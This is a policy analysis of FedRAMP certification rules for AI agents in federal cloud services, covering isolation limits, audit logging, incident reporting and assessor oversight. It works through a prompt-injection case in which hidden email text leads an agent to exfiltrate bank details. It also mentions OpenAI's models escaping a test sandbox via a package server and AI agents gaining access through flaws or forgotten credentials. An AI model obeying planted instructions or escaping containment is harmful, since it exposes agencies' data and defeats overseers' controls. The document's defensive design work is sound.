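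The third project comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed to show how existing standards for identity and permissions could work for agents. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action. The project would start with agents inside an organization and leave out those from untrusted sources.

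The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* now summarizes them and still invites comments. The practice guide that the paper described as the final product has not appeared.

The six agencies' guidance, by contrast, is finished, but it is not binding. Parts of it are too general to assess, such as the advice to use "robust input validation". Other parts are precise enough that two assessors would probably reach the same answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in it. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges and running them in areas from which they cannot write to the logs. An assessor could test each of these controls directly.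 CISA helped write the guidance and also drove the December deadline for FedRAMP's vulnerability rules, so FedRAMP could easily use the guidance as a starting text.

### One hijacked agent

Suppose a provider adds an AI agent to a certified document service, and a federal benefits office turns it on to read incoming messages and file the attachments. The office keeps 100,000 files in the service, but the agent only needs access to one folder of about 300. A stranger sends a message that contains instructions in white text on a white background. The agent follows the instructions, which are to find files containing bank details and send them to an outside address.

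The provider is responsible for keeping the agent out of other agencies' files. Under Rev5, SC-04 and the access controls cover this. No 20x indicator mentions separation between customers, so under 20x the provider would have to rely on the network and least-privilege indicators. If the provider has done this well, the damage is limited to the benefits office.

If the agent follows the hidden text and tries to upload the files to the attacker's server, the limits on outbound traffic under CNA-RNT should block the connection. But if the instruction is to email the files, the traffic will look normal, because the office emails members of the public all day. IAM-SUS might not help either, because the agent's account may not count as privileged and somebody would have to notice that something was wrong.

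The office is partly responsible for how many files the agent can find, because agencies have to apply the provider's configuration guide. If the guide explained how to confine the agent to one folder and the office chose "all files" for convenience, the office increased the possible loss from 300 files to 100,000. It also shares responsibility for a loss if it switched off an approval step that could have prevented it.

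But the product might not have those settings. If the only choices are "all files" and "off", the office can't limit the agent to some files, and none of the indicators requires the provider to build a narrower option or make the safer one the default. IAM-JIT implies that the agent should have less access, but a provider can answer that the customer asked for an agent that helps with all of its files. The office could ask for a new setting, but making it a condition might require the agency head's signature.

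The agent may also run on another company's AI model, in which case the office's messages pass through that company's systems too. FedRAMP recommends that agencies consider such third-party resources when they authorize a service, but does not require it. The arrangement is weakest in the settings, because the provider can call them the customer's choice even though the customer can choose only from the options the provider built.

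### An illustrative rule

A rule could close much of that gap by requiring the provider to build the limits. The following text illustrates such a rule in FedRAMP's style, but FedRAMP has not proposed it.

> *Isolating AI Agents (illustration only)*
>
> Providers MUST ensure that each AI agent in the cloud service offering:
>
> 1. Acts under an identity that no person or other agent uses.
> 2. Can reach only the data, tools and network destinations that its current task needs, and never more than one customer's data.
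> 3. Uses credentials that expire when the task ends or after 1 hour, whichever comes first.
> 4. Cannot delete customer data, change permissions or send data outside the customer's organization until a person approves the action.
>
> Providers MUST test these limits with a simulated hijacked agent at least once every 7 days for Class B and every 3 days for Class C.

The intervals are the same as those FedRAMP 20x already sets for checking machines. Some of the measurements are simple enough for software to take every hour, such as the number of agents running, the number of identities they use and the age of the oldest working credential.

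For the hijacking test, the provider would do better to replace the model with a simple script that has the agent's identity and permissions and always attempts forbidden actions. If the provider sent a malicious message to its real agent instead, the underlying model might detect the attack and refuse, and the provider would record a success without learning whether any of the limits work. The script tries to open a planted file belonging to a second test customer, connect to an address that is not on the list, reuse an expired credential and send a file outside without approval. The result is the number of attempts that succeed, which should be zero.

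A provider could still satisfy this wording and isolate very little. FedRAMP does not define "AI agent", so the provider could call its product an "assistant" or a "workflow" and report that it has no agents. A definition based on what the software does would be harder to avoid. It could cover any system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It would also need to cover the helper agents that some agents create for parts of a task. Otherwise, the provider could give the main agent a unique identity and let fifty helpers share another.

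Providers could stretch "current task" even more easily. If a provider defines the task as "assist the user", the agent needs access to everything the user has, and the second requirement changes nothing. The test would not catch this, because the script only tries what the provider has declared forbidden. Reporting how many files each agent could reach and how many it opened would help. If an agent can reach 100,000 files and opens 300 in a month, it is hard to argue that it needs access to all of them.

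The list of allowed network destinations can also offer little protection. A provider might allow a whole commercial storage service because one customer uses it, and an attacker can open an account there as well. Approvals can become a formality if one click covers 300 actions, or if users can choose "always allow". The provider could report how often users refused requests and how long they took to decide. Approving 5,000 requests in a row at about one second each would show that users weren't reading them.

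Each of these repairs adds a number for the provider to report and somebody to review. Too many of them would turn the rule into the kind of paperwork that 20x was supposed to replace. If FedRAMP wanted to start with fewer, the best to keep would be the hijacking test and the separation between customers, because they are the hardest to satisfy without building real protections.

### Is it too early for a rule?

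Critics' best evidence comes from the six agencies themselves, which acknowledge in their guidance that standards for agents are immature and that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. If the agencies can't test an agent properly, it seems premature to make certification depend on such a test.

This is a good argument against certifying that an agent will behave well, but it has much less force against limits that work the same way however the agent behaves. Making a credential expire after an hour, for example, is ordinary access control, and the protocols for it are years old. NIST's specialists write that the ability to issue narrow, short-lived credentials "exists today", even though the standards still have to develop for agents. Nobody has worked out how to define least privilege for an agent with an open-ended job, and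 this is the part of the illustrative rule that a provider could most easily meet in name only. FedRAMP could make that part a SHOULD for now and the rest a MUST.

The same specialists point out that even an agent with very narrow permissions may gain more access by exploiting a flaw or finding a forgotten credential, as OpenAI's agents did. An isolation rule would therefore supplement fast patching but could not replace it.

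Another worry is that a rule written now would freeze a design that is still changing. FedRAMP's yearly revisions are meant to account for new threats and technologies, according to its *Updating to 2026 Rules*, but providers can rely on the 2026 edition until the end of 2028.

How long a rule stays useful depends mostly on what it specifies. A rule requiring a particular protocol for connecting agents to tools could be obsolete within a year, while a rule that a hijacked agent must not be able to open another customer's files should still make sense when agents look quite different. The one-hour limit in the illustration is the part most open to the objection that it will become outdated. But without a number, a provider could choose 90 days. A limit that turns out to be too short would do little harm, since an agent with a long task can renew its credential after a new check.

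Providers are likely to object most strongly that isolation makes agents less useful. Customers buy an agent so that it can search widely, combine what it finds and act without asking. The six agencies accept a large loss of usefulness, advising organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to put containment ahead of efficiency. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the benefits office's agent and much of what federal agencies might want agents to do. FedRAMP seems unlikely to impose it on providers whose AI products it has been trying to certify faster.

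Better design can recover some of the lost usefulness. NIST's specialists mention approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a whole course of action in advance so that the agent does not have to ask at each step. A provider can also tighten one limit to relax another. For example, an agent asked to find everything related to an investigator's case needs to read widely. It could have that access for an hour, as long as it cannot send anything outside the office during that time. A hidden instruction might still spoil its answer, but the files would not leave the office.

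## Can certification require logs good enough to trace an AI attack?

If an agent gets past its limits or an outside attacker breaks in, the provider and its customers need an audit log to find out what happened. FedRAMP requires providers to keep logs, but its security indicators do not require them to give customers a copy or to record which AI agent acted and on whose instruction. A 2023 theft of government email showed the risk of selling security logs as an extra.

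### The email theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments, and into 503 personal accounts. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of federal officials and private experts. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use such keys to sign tokens, which show a service that a user has already logged in. With the key, the hackers could forge tokens that made them look like legitimate users to the email service. A flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens meant for consumer accounts open government mailboxes.

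State Department analysts noticed something odd on June 15. The next day they got several alerts from a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. The analysts knew which applications normally opened the department's mail, so the rule could detect unusual access. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the department.

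State had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's G5 license, which includes enhanced logging. Commerce did not have that license. On June 23, Microsoft told Commerce that it was a victim and dated the theft to June 21, but logs Microsoft supplied later showed access from June 6. Microsoft turned on the better logging for Commerce but could not provide the missing records because it had never collected them. The British victims also lacked the log, so Britain's NCSC could not check what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

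CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Other victims might therefore have caught them too, but only if they had been checking that log. The Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in detail, because it is very large and smaller organizations would struggle to analyze it.

Microsoft's own logs also had gaps. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, but it still had no answer when the Review Board finished its work in March 2024.

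The Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs, record all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, and keep those records for at least six months by default. Records for signing keys should be kept while the keys are in use and for at least two years after they expire. The Board also recommended that FedRAMP strengthen its minimum logging standards and require providers to give customers the logs for free.

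Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to give customers with standard licenses detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data, and to keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90, according to Redmondmag's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023). The most useful of these, the email access log (MailItemsAccessed), was slow to arrive. In October, Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security specialist who expected standard customers to wait until September 2024 for it. Federal civilian agencies had the expanded logs by the end of 2024, according to CISA.

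The public scandal fixed the problem at one provider, but the Review Board had found that similar logs at other providers also did not cover all types of critical business data. A FedRAMP rule would have applied to those providers too. The usual objection is that providers would raise their basic prices to cover the cost of storing logs. Microsoft expanded its logs at no extra charge, which suggests that at least a large company can bear the cost.

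### The government's own logging rules

Agencies have had their own logging rules since OMB (2021) issued memorandum M-21-31. It sorted agencies into four tiers, from EL0 (not effective) to EL3 (advanced), and gave them two years to reach EL3. Splunk, which sells log software, points out in *M-26-14* that agencies had to keep most logs for 30 months. They also had to keep full copies of some network traffic for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) reported that agencies were unlikely to detect a breach within that time, so the copies were not always worth their cost. In the email theft, the hackers had been reading mail for about a month before State noticed.

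In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for reaching the top tier (Federal News Network, *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements*, 2026). OMB has since replaced the memorandum with M-26-14, which took effect on May 22, 2026. Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that the old memorandum had improved agencies' basic abilities, but that storing vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them.

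The new memorandum calls for agencies to collect logs both to spot attacks as they happen and to investigate them afterward. Its deadlines run from the date CISA published its technical guidance, which was August 20 according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Analysts can use a "searchable" log immediately, but they may have to fetch a "retrievable" one from an archive first.

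| Level | Deadline | Machines and software with usable logs | Retention | Protection of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 18, 2026 | 50% | 6 months retrievable | Stored |
| 2 | February 16, 2027 | 80% | 12 months retrievable | Encrypted in storage |
| 3 | July 6, 2027 | 90% | 3 months searchable, 12 months retrievable | Also encrypted in transit and regularly checked for changes |
| 4 | None | 95% | 6 months searchable, 12 months retrievable | Also temporary access only, and two approvals to retire old logs |

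GAO's count therefore describes compliance with a rule that no longer exists, and the first deadline under the new one has not yet arrived. The new memorandum also seems to contradict itself. Its minimum requirements include keeping logs searchable for six months, but an agency can meet every level in its table that has a deadline by keeping them searchable for only three months.

M-26-14 applies to cloud providers only indirectly. It covers systems that other companies run on an agency's behalf, but FedRAMP does not put most commercial cloud services in that category. Vought still expects agencies to be able to tell who did what and which data an intruder opened, changed or destroyed. For a cloud service, agencies usually need the provider's logs to do that, as Commerce discovered.

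### What FedRAMP requires

On the 20x route, FedRAMP has five indicators for monitoring, logging and auditing, four of them about logs. Under "Logging Event Types" (MLA-LET), a provider keeps a list of the events to log and checks that it logs them. "Operating SIEM Capability" (MLA-OSM) requires a central, tamper-resistant logging system. "Reviewing Logs" (MLA-RVL) requires providers to review and audit logs "persistently". "Authorizing Log Access" (MLA-ALA), which is optional for some providers, limits who can read the logs. The fifth indicator covers testing configurations. A separate indicator, under change management, requires providers to log changes to the service.

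These indicators would support a good logging system, but a provider could also satisfy them with a poor one. The provider writes its own list of events to log, so it can leave out the actions of its AI agents. "Persistently" can mean once a year, which is too infrequent to help against an intrusion that takes three hours. None of the indicators sets a retention period or includes the Review Board's recommendation on free logs for customers.

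Rev5 providers follow the "AU" family of controls in the SP 800-53 catalog, which cover which events to log, what each record contains, time stamps, review, protection and retention. AU-10, "Non-repudiation", comes closest to covering agents. It requires strong evidence that a particular person, or a process acting on that person's behalf, performed an action. In October 2026 FedRAMP added AU-10 to the related controls for three of its 20x indicators, including MLA-LET. But AU-10 accepts evidence about either the person or the process, and investigators need to distinguish between the two after a hijacking.

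### How soon must a provider report an attack?

FedRAMP's old procedures gave providers one hour to report any suspected or confirmed incident, but FedRAMP admits that most providers were not following them properly. In April 2026 it proposed a replacement, RFC-0031, with deadlines that depend on the provider's class and the harm to agencies, rated on the same N1 to N5 scale as vulnerabilities. The proposal would have given a Class D provider 15 minutes to report an N5 incident, 30 minutes for N4 and an hour for anything less, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment On Overhaul To Incident Communications Procedures* (2026).

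After the comment period, FedRAMP kept the structure and tightened several deadlines. These are the final limits for incidents rated N3 to N5 in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*:

| Class | First report | Updates | Final report, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 hours | Every business day | 3 business days |
| C | 1 hour | Every 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | 15 minutes | Every 3 hours | 3 hours |

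FedRAMP requires all of these, unlike the limits for fixing flaws, but for Class A it only recommends the first report and the updates. Providers seeking a new 20x certification have had to follow the rules since July 4, 2026. They become mandatory for Rev5 on January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June for services already certified.

The deadlines are less strict than they look, because the clock starts only after the provider decides that an incident is reportable and, if it chooses to, rates the harm. The rules require a "prompt" evaluation, but FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) states that a provider that regularly waits days before evaluating incidents is not violating the procedures, though its customers may reconsider using it. A Class D provider could therefore take three days to evaluate an intrusion, report it 15 minutes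 later and still meet the deadline.

FedRAMP also narrowed the incidents providers must report to those that have exposed or altered federal customers' data, or probably will. A separate rule covers outages. Providers no longer report to CISA, because only the affected agency knows how sensitive its data is. This is reasonable for judging harm, but if an AI-run campaign hits twenty providers in a night, CISA has to wait for each agency to report it.

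A first report should include a timeline, the source of detection and a list of agencies likely to be affected. Later reports add the root cause and technical signs of the attack. A provider with poor logs can leave much of this out, since FedRAMP asks only for available information. In the same notice, FedRAMP gave an AI agent with far too many permissions as an example of a possible cause of an N5 incident.

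### What a log of an AI agent needs

Suppose a caseworker named Ortiz turns on an AI agent that works through her account in her office's document service. An ordinary log might contain the line "10:14:07, user Ortiz, opened file 4471, allowed". Ortiz may have opened the file herself, she may have asked the agent to open it, or the agent may have followed instructions that a stranger hid in an email. The line would be the same in all three cases, because the service records which account made the request, and Ortiz and the agent use the same one. An investigator could wrongly blame Ortiz, or see nothing suspicious because she is allowed to open the file.

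A rule like Big Yellow Taxi might not detect a hijacked agent. The rule depended on recognizing unusual behavior by the applications that opened mail, and the agent would be working through an approved application.

A more useful record would have these additional fields:

| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Filing agent 7 | Which agent acted |
| Person served | Ortiz | Whose authority it used |
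| Instruction | "File today's attachments", from Ortiz at 10:13 | What she asked for |
| Material read | Email 8812, from an outside sender | Where a hidden instruction could have come from |
| Tool and settings | File search for "bank details" | What the agent tried to do |
| Model version | The exact version that was running | Which model to use when repeating the test |
| Permission | Allowed by rule 12, no human approval | Which limit failed |
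| Task number | 55310, on every record of the task | Which actions belong together |

No FedRAMP rule lists these fields. *Observability / Structured Logging*, an engineering reference page, recommends several of them, including the prompt, the sources retrieved, the tools called and a shared number to connect the records. The Cyber Safety Review Board had similarly recommended linking all the tokens that come from one login, because the logs Microsoft gave customers didn't connect the tokens the hackers used, which made those tokens hard to track.

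The instruction behind the agent's actions is the hardest part to establish. The log can prove that the agent read email 8812 before searching for bank details, but not that the email caused the search. Investigators can test whether it did by giving the same model the same task several times, with and without the email. They need the exact version of the model because another version might ignore the text hidden in the email.

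The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA similarly treats the output of AI log-analysis tools as derived data rather than as an authoritative record. The log should therefore come from the software that carries out the agent's requests, not from the agent.

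These fields help only with agents that the provider or its customers run. An outside attacker's agent will not identify itself or reveal its prompt. To trace it, the provider has to rely on ordinary records of accounts, network addresses and commands, and on any information that the company whose model the attacker used can provide.

### How much would it cost to store?

Storage for agent logs is cheap if the provider separates short records from full text. The figures below are assumptions for illustration, not measurements:

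- A provider runs 1,000 agents for federal customers.
- Each agent takes 2,000 actions a day, for a total of 2 million records.
- A short record, with the fields above but only a reference to the text, takes 2 kilobytes.
- A full record, with the new text the agent read and wrote, takes 50 kilobytes.

| Period | Short records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes |
| 6 months | 0.7 terabytes | 18 terabytes |
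| 12 months | 1.5 terabytes | 37 terabytes |
| 30 months, as under M-21-31 | 3.7 terabytes | 91 terabytes |

Suppose archive storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month and log-analysis software costs $2 per gigabyte loaded. If the provider loads every full record and keeps a year of them, it pays about $82,000 a year, nearly all of it for the software. If it loads only the short records and archives the full ones, it pays about $12,000 a year, or $12 per agent. Even if these prices are several times too low, cost is a weak argument against keeping a year of agent logs.

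Poor design could make the logs much larger. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to its model at every step. In a task of 20 steps that each add 50 kilobytes, saving only the new text takes 1 megabyte, while saving the whole prompt every time takes 10.5 megabytes. An attack itself produces relatively little data. At 50 kilobytes each, the roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face would fit in less than 1 gigabyte.

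### Who reads the log, and who can change it?

A complete log can help stop an attack only if a person or a program reads it in time. According to Help Net Security, CISA warns that a log can be useless in a real incident if it arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable time stamps. The usual remedy is to have software raise an alert within minutes and, for the clearest signs of attack, cut off the account automatically. A provider can test this by having a harmless script open a planted file and measuring how long the alert takes. FedRAMP could ask for that time, which would be more informative than a statement that the provider reviews its logs "persistently".

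AI models can read far more of a log than people can, and CISA's guidance allows agencies to use them to detect and sort suspicious events. Under that guidance, people should review actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. Waiting for review could conflict with the need to act within minutes, unless staff agree in advance on which accounts the software may suspend. Agent logs also contain text written by strangers, so an attacker could hide instructions in them for the model reading them. That model should be able to raise alerts but not dismiss them or delete records.

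Intruders may also try to alter the log. Using credentials that the agents and ordinary administrators do not have, a provider can immediately send each record to a separate system where nobody can change or delete it for a fixed time. It can also store a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the record. If each hash is also calculated from the previous one, an edit causes a mismatch in every hash from that point on. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the provider needs to keep a recent one somewhere else. These measures don't help if the intruder switches off logging before acting, so the provider also needs an alarm for when records stop arriving.

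Full records of prompts create a privacy problem that ordinary logs mostly avoid. A log of Ortiz's agent could contain applicants' bank details, medical histories and any passwords that people pasted into messages, so an intruder who stole it might not need the original files. Providers can reduce the risk by removing passwords and keys before saving a record, encrypting the full text separately, and letting investigators open it only for a specific incident and with a second person's approval. FedRAMP makes limits on log access optional for some providers, which is hard to defend once the logs contain whole conversations.

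A provider can also delete the full text sooner than the short records, for example after 90 days, unless an investigation is under way. But if an intrusion came to light in the fourth month, investigators would have a list of what the agent did and no copy of the message that hijacked it. Automatic redaction can also lose this evidence, because a filter that removes suspicious or sensitive text may remove the attacker's instruction.

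## Can anyone check that certified providers comply?

A provider can promise fast patches, isolated agents and complete logs without delivering any of them. FedRAMP checks for this in three ways: an independent assessor examines the service, the provider runs automated checks on itself, and FedRAMP's staff review the results. These methods can detect missing or broken protections, but they are less likely to reveal that a protection working as described would not stop an attacker. FedRAMP has threatened to revoke the certifications of providers that ignore its emails, but there is less evidence that it punishes poor security.

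### What the assessor examines

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to check each year whether each security measure exists and works as intended. For a firewall, for example, the provider shows the assessor that rules for blocking traffic are in place and that the firewall is blocking traffic. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the technology itself, including the code where appropriate, and not to rely on documents or screenshots alone.

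An examination like this can expose a false or outdated claim. Its main weakness is the long interval between assessments. If an engineer removes a firewall rule a week after the assessor leaves, the next assessor may not discover the change for nearly a year.

Some gaps can last longer under Rev5. Assessors must examine certain controls every year, but they can spread the rest over three years unless the last assessment found a problem. FedRAMP recommends examining all the controls every time. Even for Class D, the yearly list leaves out AU-09, which protects logs from tampering, and SC-04, the control that comes closest to separating customers. Both would matter a lot once an AI attacker is inside a service.

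Assessors also have little room to go beyond the written rules. In its guidance on the 2026 changes, FedRAMP tells them not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements that don't appear on its website. This protects providers from an assessor's personal preferences. But FedRAMP's security indicators never mention AI agents, so if an assessor insisted on a separate identity for each agent, the provider could object that this was a ghost rule.

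The written rules also do not settle how thoroughly assessors must test. After its second 20x pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors had been unsure how deep and broad their testing needed to be. An assessor can therefore test superficially without clearly breaking a rule.

### Paid by the company they examine

Providers choose and pay their assessors. An assessor who reports many problems risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the assessor can accept a doubtful explanation more readily or describe a serious problem in mild words.

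FedRAMP has several safeguards against this. The recognition rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June require assessors to have accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which checks them every year and fully reassesses them every two years. An assessor may not examine a service within two years of advising on it. If the accreditor finds a problem, the assessor has 75 days to correct it before FedRAMP publicly marks the firm as "in remediation". FedRAMP can also revoke recognition, and a firm that loses it twice can never get it back.

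The provider must also publish the assessor's summaries in its certification package without changing their meaning, and the assessor must check that it did. The overall summary must include failures and disputes. When FedRAMP makes the certification decision, assessors no longer recommend whether to certify the service. This probably helps, because a favorable recommendation was the most valuable thing a client could press an assessor for. But agencies that sponsor a Rev5 provider still mostly rely on the assessor for a complete recommendation.

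The ban on advising still allows assessors to give advice during an assessment if it does not compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP prohibits statements such as "if you implement it like this then you will pass", but an experienced engineer can convey the same message less directly.

FedRAMP describes its 2026 changes to assessor recognition as minimal, and the only significant one requires assessors to complete at least two assessments every two years. When FedRAMP proposed this, some firms objected that they had paid for accreditation solely to sell advice, which FedRAMP took as an argument for the rule. The change should remove firms that use the government's recognition as advertising, but it also gives a small assessor with two clients a stronger reason to keep both satisfied.

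None of these changes affects who pays. The recognition rules don't let FedRAMP assign assessors, and they don't require providers to change assessors periodically.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the payments distort results. An assessor had examined Microsoft's GCC High before FedRAMP's reviewers said they could not vouch for it. An examination can therefore leave large questions open, but money may not have been the reason in this case. Researchers could learn more by comparing assessors' prices with the number of problems they find. FedRAMP proposed making providers report what assessments cost, but dropped the idea in February 2026 after public comment. FedRAMP could test for distortion more directly by re-examining a random sample of services and comparing its findings with the assessors'. The prospect of a second examination might also make assessors stricter.

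### How the automated checks work

Automated checks address the timing problem, because they run all year. FedRAMP calls this "persistent validation", and on the 20x route it applies to every Key Security Indicator. Take a Class C provider with 400 machines that process customers' files, and the indicator "Restricting Network Traffic":

1. The provider decides what the indicator means for its own service. It might decide that the 400 machines may connect only to addresses on an approved list.
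2. It builds at least two automated checks. One reads each machine's settings and compares them with the list. The other tries to connect from each machine to a forbidden address and confirms that the attempt fails.
3. It runs both checks at least once every three days. At Class B the interval is seven days, and at Class A FedRAMP only recommends a monthly check. The 2026 rules set no interval for 20x at Class D, which FedRAMP is still developing.
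4. If a machine fails, the provider records a vulnerability, rates it, deals with it and reports it to customers.
5. Once a year, an assessor examines the indicator and the checks behind it.

Providers must check anything that is not a machine, such as a staff procedure, at least once every three months.

The fourth step puts a failed check in the same queue as a software flaw, with the same recommended deadlines. Under the older approach, a failed control could sit in a compliance file that the engineers never opened. *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, FedRAMP's rules for the 20x pilot, told providers to treat any problem that validation finds as a vulnerability. The 2026 rules have the same effect because they make this kind of checking part of vulnerability detection. FedRAMP even counts an out-of-date statement in a provider's security documentation as a vulnerability.

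A check that stops working is a vulnerability too. Without that rule, a provider could mistake a crashed script for a month without problems.

The checks are good at catching drift, when a system gradually departs from its intended settings. They can reveal a deleted firewall rule within three days, while an assessor might take a year to find it. They are also harder to fake than a screenshot, because an assessor can read the code and compare months of results.

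But the provider writes the checks, so someone else has to review them. The pilot rules required assessors to examine whether the checks were effective and complete, and whether they covered every system on the provider's list. They also banned screenshots and similar static output as evidence in most cases. The final assessment rules are more general. They omit the list of things to examine and turn the ban on screenshots into an explanatory note. In separate guidance, FedRAMP still expects 20x assessors to examine providers' "validation systems".

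In the pilot, FedRAMP could review a submission much faster if the assessor had read the code of the checks and the provider had clearly defined what would count as a failure. This suggests that some providers had not clearly defined failure, and a check without a clear definition is unlikely to fail.

Many providers buy software or advice to help produce this evidence. FedRAMP holds the provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the evidence, even when an assessor, adviser or outside tool supplied it, but someone still has to notice when it is false.

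### A perfect record on an exposed system

Suppose all 400 machines pass every time. After six months, the provider can show about 49,000 successful results and no failures.

The approved list includes an internal server that the machines download software packages from. That server has to reach the internet to fetch new packages, and it has a flaw nobody has discovered. An AI agent that hijacks one of the 400 machines can take over the package server and send customers' files out through it. Both checks will keep passing, because no machine has connected to anything outside its list. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July through a server of this kind.

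The provider in the example has not cheated. The indicator calls for it to review whether its machines are "appropriately configured" to limit traffic, and they do limit it. More than half of the indicators FedRAMP has written similarly call for a provider to review something "persistently". A team can hold every review on schedule and overlook the same route each time. An assessor might find the route by asking what the package server can reach, but nothing in the results would give the assessor a reason to ask.

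### Testing with AI attackers

An adversarial test could find that route. The tester would start with control of one of the 400 machines and pursue a goal, such as sending a planted file to an outside address. The result would depend on whether the file got out, not on whether the route was on an approved list.

Human testers are expensive, so companies tend to hire them for short engagements months apart. AI agents could repeat the test every week and try far more attack routes. They are probably good enough to be useful, given how well the strongest models did on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

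No FedRAMP rule on detecting vulnerabilities or assessing providers requires testing by AI agents. Rev5 comes closest, because the yearly assessment at Classes C and D must cover penetration tests by an independent party and red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a real attacker. The assessment rules don't specify whether the tester has to be human. The 20x route has no indicator for red-team exercises. Its providers must look for vulnerabilities with "appropriate techniques", and FedRAMP mentions penetration testing and rewards for outside researchers only as examples.

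A Class C provider that moves from Rev5 to 20x is therefore no longer specifically required to have someone attack its service, and instead relies on frequent checks that it designs itself. This is a worse defense against AI attackers, but FedRAMP could restore the requirement by adding one indicator.

A provider could get a clean report under such a rule by using a weak model and truthfully saying that it found nothing. To prevent this, the assessor could plant ten weaknesses before the test and publish how many the agent found. If the agent found only two, its failure to find anything else would be little evidence that the system was secure.

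The tests could also do damage. The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of AI models' hacking ability, and a cloud provider would run its tests next to real customers' data. Testing a copy of the service is safer, but engineers can only copy what they know about, so the copy may lack a forgotten server that an attacker would use. A sensible compromise might be to let AI agents search the copy freely and have people confirm the important findings on the live service.

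### What FedRAMP's reviewers can see

FedRAMP's own reviewers can compare the assessor's findings with the provider's evidence. They also see many providers, so they can recognize when one gives vaguer answers than its competitors, as Microsoft did on GCC High. FedRAMP now expects assessors to take part in its review and explain their methods and concerns.

The reviewers mostly depend on what the provider and assessor send them. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but only if it has specifically prioritized that service, and it calls this "extremely rare". If neither the provider nor the assessor noticed the package server, a reviewer is unlikely to hear about it.

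### Do providers answer their email?

FedRAMP also needs to reach providers quickly when attackers are exploiting a new flaw. In September 2025, CISA issued an emergency directive about attacks on Cisco devices. FedRAMP tried to pass the instructions on, but said its messages "systematically failed" to reach providers because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. Since January 2026, every certified provider has had to keep a working security inbox, which FedRAMP tests each quarter.

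FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) describes the first test of services' emergency contact inboxes, on March 9. FedRAMP wrote to 635 services and 80% answered. Of those, 93% met the deadline, so about three-quarters of all services answered on time. Response rates were 88% for high-impact services, 77% for moderate ones and 80% for low ones. FedRAMP concluded that the inbox was "working as intended", which is generous given that one in five emergency contacts did not answer.

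In July the response rate rose to 99%. Providers had a week to respond and got up to four reminders. FedRAMP also asked agencies that used the unresponsive services to help contact the providers. Some providers answered late, but FedRAMP did not say how many or which ones. It did name the ten services that did not respond, seven at Class C and three at Class B. They included products from Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal and the security company Forcepoint. The most common mistake FedRAMP sees is an inbox that cannot receive its email.

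The March test came during a grace period, but in July a provider that didn't respond could lose its certification. The improvement is fairly good evidence that a credible threat changes what providers do, though the reminders and earlier practice probably helped too. Filling in a form within a week takes little effort, so the result is only weak evidence that the same threat would make a provider rebuild its network.

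FedRAMP has also had to relay real emergencies:

| CISA directive | Affected products | FedRAMP's notice | What providers had to do | If a provider did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26-01 | F5 network devices | October 15, 2025 | Patch or otherwise address affected devices by October 22 | Agencies should assume it was not affected |
| 26-03 | Cisco SD-WAN, which manages networks across several sites | Evening of February 25, 2026 | Patch and report by 5 p.m. on February 27 | No inbox penalty, but possibly others |
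| 25-03, updated | Cisco firewalls | April 23, 2026 | Patch by the end of April 24, then unplug the devices and report by April 29 | Public notice that it was not following the inbox rules |

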